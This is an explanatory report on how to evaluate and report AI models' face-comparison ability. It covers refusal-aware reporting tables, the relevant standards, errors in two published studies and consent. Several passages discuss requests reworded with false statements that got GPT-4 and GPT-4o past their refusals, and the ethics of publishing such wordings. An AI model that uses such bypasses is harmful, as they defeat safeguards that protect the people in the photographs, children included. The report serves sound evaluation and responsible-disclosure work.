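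Evaluators may need legal advice before they choose what to measure. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance (a US civil rights group) and 17 other organisations argue that legal and compliance staff should help set an evaluation's objectives.

### A reporting table

In this invented example, an evaluator tested Model X on 500 same-person pairs and 500 different-person pairs of adult volunteers. She first sent plain requests, then tested a version that the developer had trained without refusals.

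| Invented example | Plain request (default behaviour) | Version without refusal training (underlying ability) |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and test dates | Model X 2.1; 1–5 September 2026 | Research build of 2.1; 8–12 September 2026 |
| Access route | Public programming interface, safeguards on | Private access under contract, safeguards off |
| Number of wordings | 6, all truthful and fixed in advance | The same 6 |
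| Repeats | 5 for each pair and wording | 5 for each pair and wording |
| Answer rate | 40% (same-person pairs 30%, different-person pairs 50%) | 96% (both kinds of pair) |
| Reasons for non-answers | Refusal 54%, image shows too little 4%, unusable format 2% | Refusal 1%, image shows too little 2%, unusable format 1% |
| Accuracy on answered items | 94.5% | 92.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 37.8% | 88.8% |
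| False match rate, answered pairs | 4% | 5% |
| False non-match rate, answered pairs | 8% | 10% |
| Range of overall accuracy across wordings | 24–51% | 87–90% |
| Grader and its error | Language model; wrong on 2% of clear and 12% of hedged replies in a human check | Same grader; wrong on 1% and 9% |
| Elicitation effort | None | Best of 3 answer formats, chosen on 60 separate pairs; 12 hours' work; no retraining |

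Accuracy on answered items is 2 points higher in the first column, although the first model is no better at comparing faces. Half a point of the gap comes from the mix of pairs, because 250 of its 400 answers were for different-person pairs, on which it makes fewer mistakes. The other 1.5 points come from its lower error rates, which are probably due to it refusing some of the harder pairs.

To avoid inflating the score, the evaluator chose the answer format using pairs that were kept out of the final test. The International Network calls skipping this step one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final result as a starting point, but says that the absolute number of items usually matters more than the percentages. For face verification, using 70% for tuning would usually be too much, because measuring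 low error rates takes many pairs.

The full record should also name the company that ran the model, since different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. It should include the grader's version. NFHA warns that an evaluation can stop working when a company withdraws the grading model. In NFHA's own test of housing recommendations, people checking the raw data found errors that the automated scoring had missed.

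### The headline, and what never to average

The headline should give the answer rate, both error rates, and the test conditions. For Model X it could read: "Model X answered 40% of face comparisons when asked plainly, and a version without refusal training answered 96%. Among the pairs it answered, the version without refusal training wrongly matched 5% of different-person pairs and wrongly rejected 10% of same-person pairs."

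An evaluator should never average the two columns. The mean of 37.8% and 88.8% is 63.3%, which describes neither the product nor the research version. Averaging plain and reworded requests is just as misleading, because the result depends on how many of each the evaluator wrote. If five plain wordings each have an answer rate of 2% and one reworded request has 98%, the mean is 18%, but with five of each it would be 50%. An average over truthful wordings fixed in advance is fine, as long as the range appears beside it.

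A report also needs to give the two error rates separately. Overall accuracy can't replace them because it depends on the share of pairs that show different people. If that share is nine in ten, a model that always outputs "different" is 90% accurate.

Results for different groups of people also need separate rows. Suppose a model gets 4% of pairs wrong in a group that supplies 900 pairs, and 24% wrong in a group that supplies 100. The overall error rate is 6%, which hides the second group's result almost completely. NFHA asks for results broken down by legally protected group in high-stakes uses, including housing, employment and criminal justice. Verification, identification and age estimation should have separate tables.

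### What the standards require

The US guidance on benchmark tests, AI 800-2, is voluntary and, as far as public documents show, still a draft. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the first public draft came out on 30 January 2026 and was open for comment until 31 March. The International Network's July guide still links to that draft. Judging by Princeton University's response, the draft appears to cover many rows of the table, including sensitivity to prompts, the number of trials, item-by-item results and carefully qualified claims. None of the practices discussed in that response covers how to count refusals. A companion NIST document, AI 800-3, uses results from 22 models to show how statistical models can be used to quantify a score's uncertainty more precisely.

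The International Network addresses refusals more directly. It asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off, justify the choice, and document any attempt to bypass them, including the methods and their effects. It also recommends reading transcripts for subtle refusals. However, its guide does not cover refusal testing and gives no rule on whether to count a refusal as a wrong answer, so two evaluators could both follow it and report 37.8% and 94.5% for the same plain requests to Model X.

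*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for developers' chemical and biological tests, so it doesn't apply to biometric ones. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. A biometric evaluator could grade each criterion the same way but should not add up the points, because good marks elsewhere could then make up for failing to report the answer rate.

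The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and its safety chapter is for developers of the most capable models. The chapter singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Biometric recognition is not among them. The International Network notes that Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These requirements do not set a scoring rule for refusals, but together they favour a table with two columns, because counting refusals as inability would undermine internal validity, and testing only a version without refusals would provide little information about the product people use.

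ISO/IEC 19795, the international standard for biometric testing, has the most precise rules on error rates. Its closest category to a refusal is failure to acquire, but it has no category for a system that declines on policy grounds to compare two good photographs.

### Two papers against the table

Neither of these two studies of reworded requests reports enough to fill in the table:

| | Hassanpour and colleagues | Jain and colleagues |
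|---|---|---|
| Model version and test dates | "GPT-4"; no dates | "ChatGPT-4o"; no dates |
| Number of wordings scored | One for each task | Several templates; a limited check of wordings, without figures |
| Answer rate on faces | Missing | Missing |
| Both error rates | Missing | No false match rate |
| Range across wordings | Missing | Missing |
| Repeats | Missing | Mentions "trials" but not how many |
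| Grader and its error | GPT-4; no error rate | Human inspection of surgery pairs; otherwise unclear |
| Elicitation effort | Missing | Missing |

Hassanpour and colleagues report that GPT-4 estimated age correctly for 299 of 400 photographs, which they give as 74.25%. But 299 of 400 is 74.75%, and 74.25% would be 297 photographs. Without item-by-item results, a reader can't tell which number is wrong. The difference hardly affects the conclusion, and the grading is a greater concern. For age and gender, the researchers gave GPT-4 the correct answer and asked whether its earlier reply agreed with it, so GPT-4 could have marked an ambiguous reply as correct.

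The abstract and results section by Jain and colleagues disagree on several figures:

| | Abstract | Results section |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, gender | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, same child across years | 100% | 92% |
| DeepFace, same child across years | 67% | 68% |
| GPT-4o, before and after surgery | 95% | 87% |

The identity figures in the abstract, 100% for GPT-4o and 67% for DeepFace, may come from only nine comparisons, apparently of one child at different ages. In the table that lists them, GPT-4o judged all nine to be the same person and DeepFace accepted six. Even if the nine comparisons were independent, a 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o would run from about 70% to 100%.

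The age results also seem to rest on few pictures. The collection has 7,990 images, but Jain and colleagues print only 38 age estimates from each system, for seven children. The average error in those estimates is 1.8 years for GPT-4o and 15.3 for DeepFace, the same as their overall figures. By their midpoint rule, 30 of GPT-4o's 38 estimates (79%) are within two years of the true age, rather than the 82% they report.

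The surgery counts don't produce the stated 87% either. GPT-4o judged that 11 of the 15 pairs showed the same child, while manual inspection found that 10 of the 15 did. If GPT-4o correctly matched *k* of those 10, it wrongly matched 11 − *k* of the other five and correctly rejected *k* − 6, making 2*k* − 6 correct judgements. That total must be even, but 87% of 15 pairs corresponds to 13 correct judgements.

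Jain and colleagues describe the collection as before-and-after pictures of 15 patients. If every pair shows one patient, GPT-4o got 11 of 15 right, or 73%. The 10 may refer only to the pairs that GPT-4o had matched. But then 13 correct judgements would mean that three of the four remaining pairs showed different children, which would not fit that description.

### Whether to publish a wording that defeats a refusal

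Hassanpour and colleagues print the rewordings that got GPT-4 to answer, and they don't report having notified OpenAI. Researchers disagree about whether papers should include such wordings.

The main argument for publishing the exact wording that got past a model's refusals is that others can then replicate the result. Small changes of format can move a score by many points, so a general description of the wording may not be enough. Outsiders can also use the published wording to check whether the developer has fixed the problem. Publication might add little risk if such wordings are easy to find, as Tömekçe and colleagues suggest when they call current safeguards ineffective against simple evasion.

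The argument against publishing a wording that works is that anyone can copy it, including a stalker with no technical skill. Such wordings can also stay useful for a long time. Jain and colleagues, who cite the earlier paper, used the same kind of false statement on GPT-4o the following year and got answers. If wordings are easy to find, there is also less reason to print them, because a researcher who wants to replicate the result could find one too. Exact replication may be impossible anyway once the developer has withdrawn the tested version.

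Partial disclosure is usually the better choice. Readers can judge how well the safeguard held if the evaluator publishes the kind of change she made to the wording, whether it included a false statement, how many wordings she tried, and the answer rate and accuracy before and after. She can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the exact wording plus some random text. The hash doesn't reveal the wording, but if she later gives a reviewer both texts, the reviewer can confirm that she hasn't changed the wording.

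Researchers who need the full text can get it through controlled access. The evaluator could deposit it with an independent body that checks who the researchers are, what they plan to do and how they will store it. The developer should not be the only holder, because it has an interest in keeping an embarrassing result quiet.

The developer should still get notice before publication. Tömekçe and colleagues contacted OpenAI and Google before making their work public, and gave both companies access to the data, prompts and results. The evaluator should finish her measurements first, since the developer may change the model as soon as it learns of the problem. After a fix, she should retest with a wording of the same kind that the developer has not seen. If the model refuses the reported wording but answers the new one, the developer has blocked only the wording it was shown. Notice helps much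 less with open-weight models, because people who already have a copy can keep using it.

### Consent from the people in the pictures

Jain and colleagues print example faces of the child actors and the surgery patients. They defend using the pictures by saying the collections are publicly available, and add that real-world use should require explicit consent.

The photographs' public availability is a weak defence, because a child actor's parents may have agreed to publicity photographs, and a patient's parents to pictures in a medical collection, without agreeing that researchers could send them to an AI company. The surgery pictures also reveal health information, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The false statement in the requests makes the problem more serious, because it could also get past safeguards meant to protect real children.

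An evaluator can often avoid using current photographs of children. Adults can consent to the use of their own childhood photographs, which can be paired with recent ones to span many years. Adults who had facial surgery in childhood could do the same. If a test needs pictures of today's children, the evaluator should get a parent's permission, the child's own agreement and approval from an ethics board. She should also run the model on her own machines so that the pictures stay there.

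The consent form should name any company that will receive the pictures and state how long it may keep them. It should also explain what happens if a volunteer withdraws, because the evaluator can delete her own copies but needs a contract to make a company delete its. The form should ask separately for permission to print a face, since nobody can recall a published paper. Tömekçe and colleagues covered the person in one of their printed examples and replaced a real location in another.
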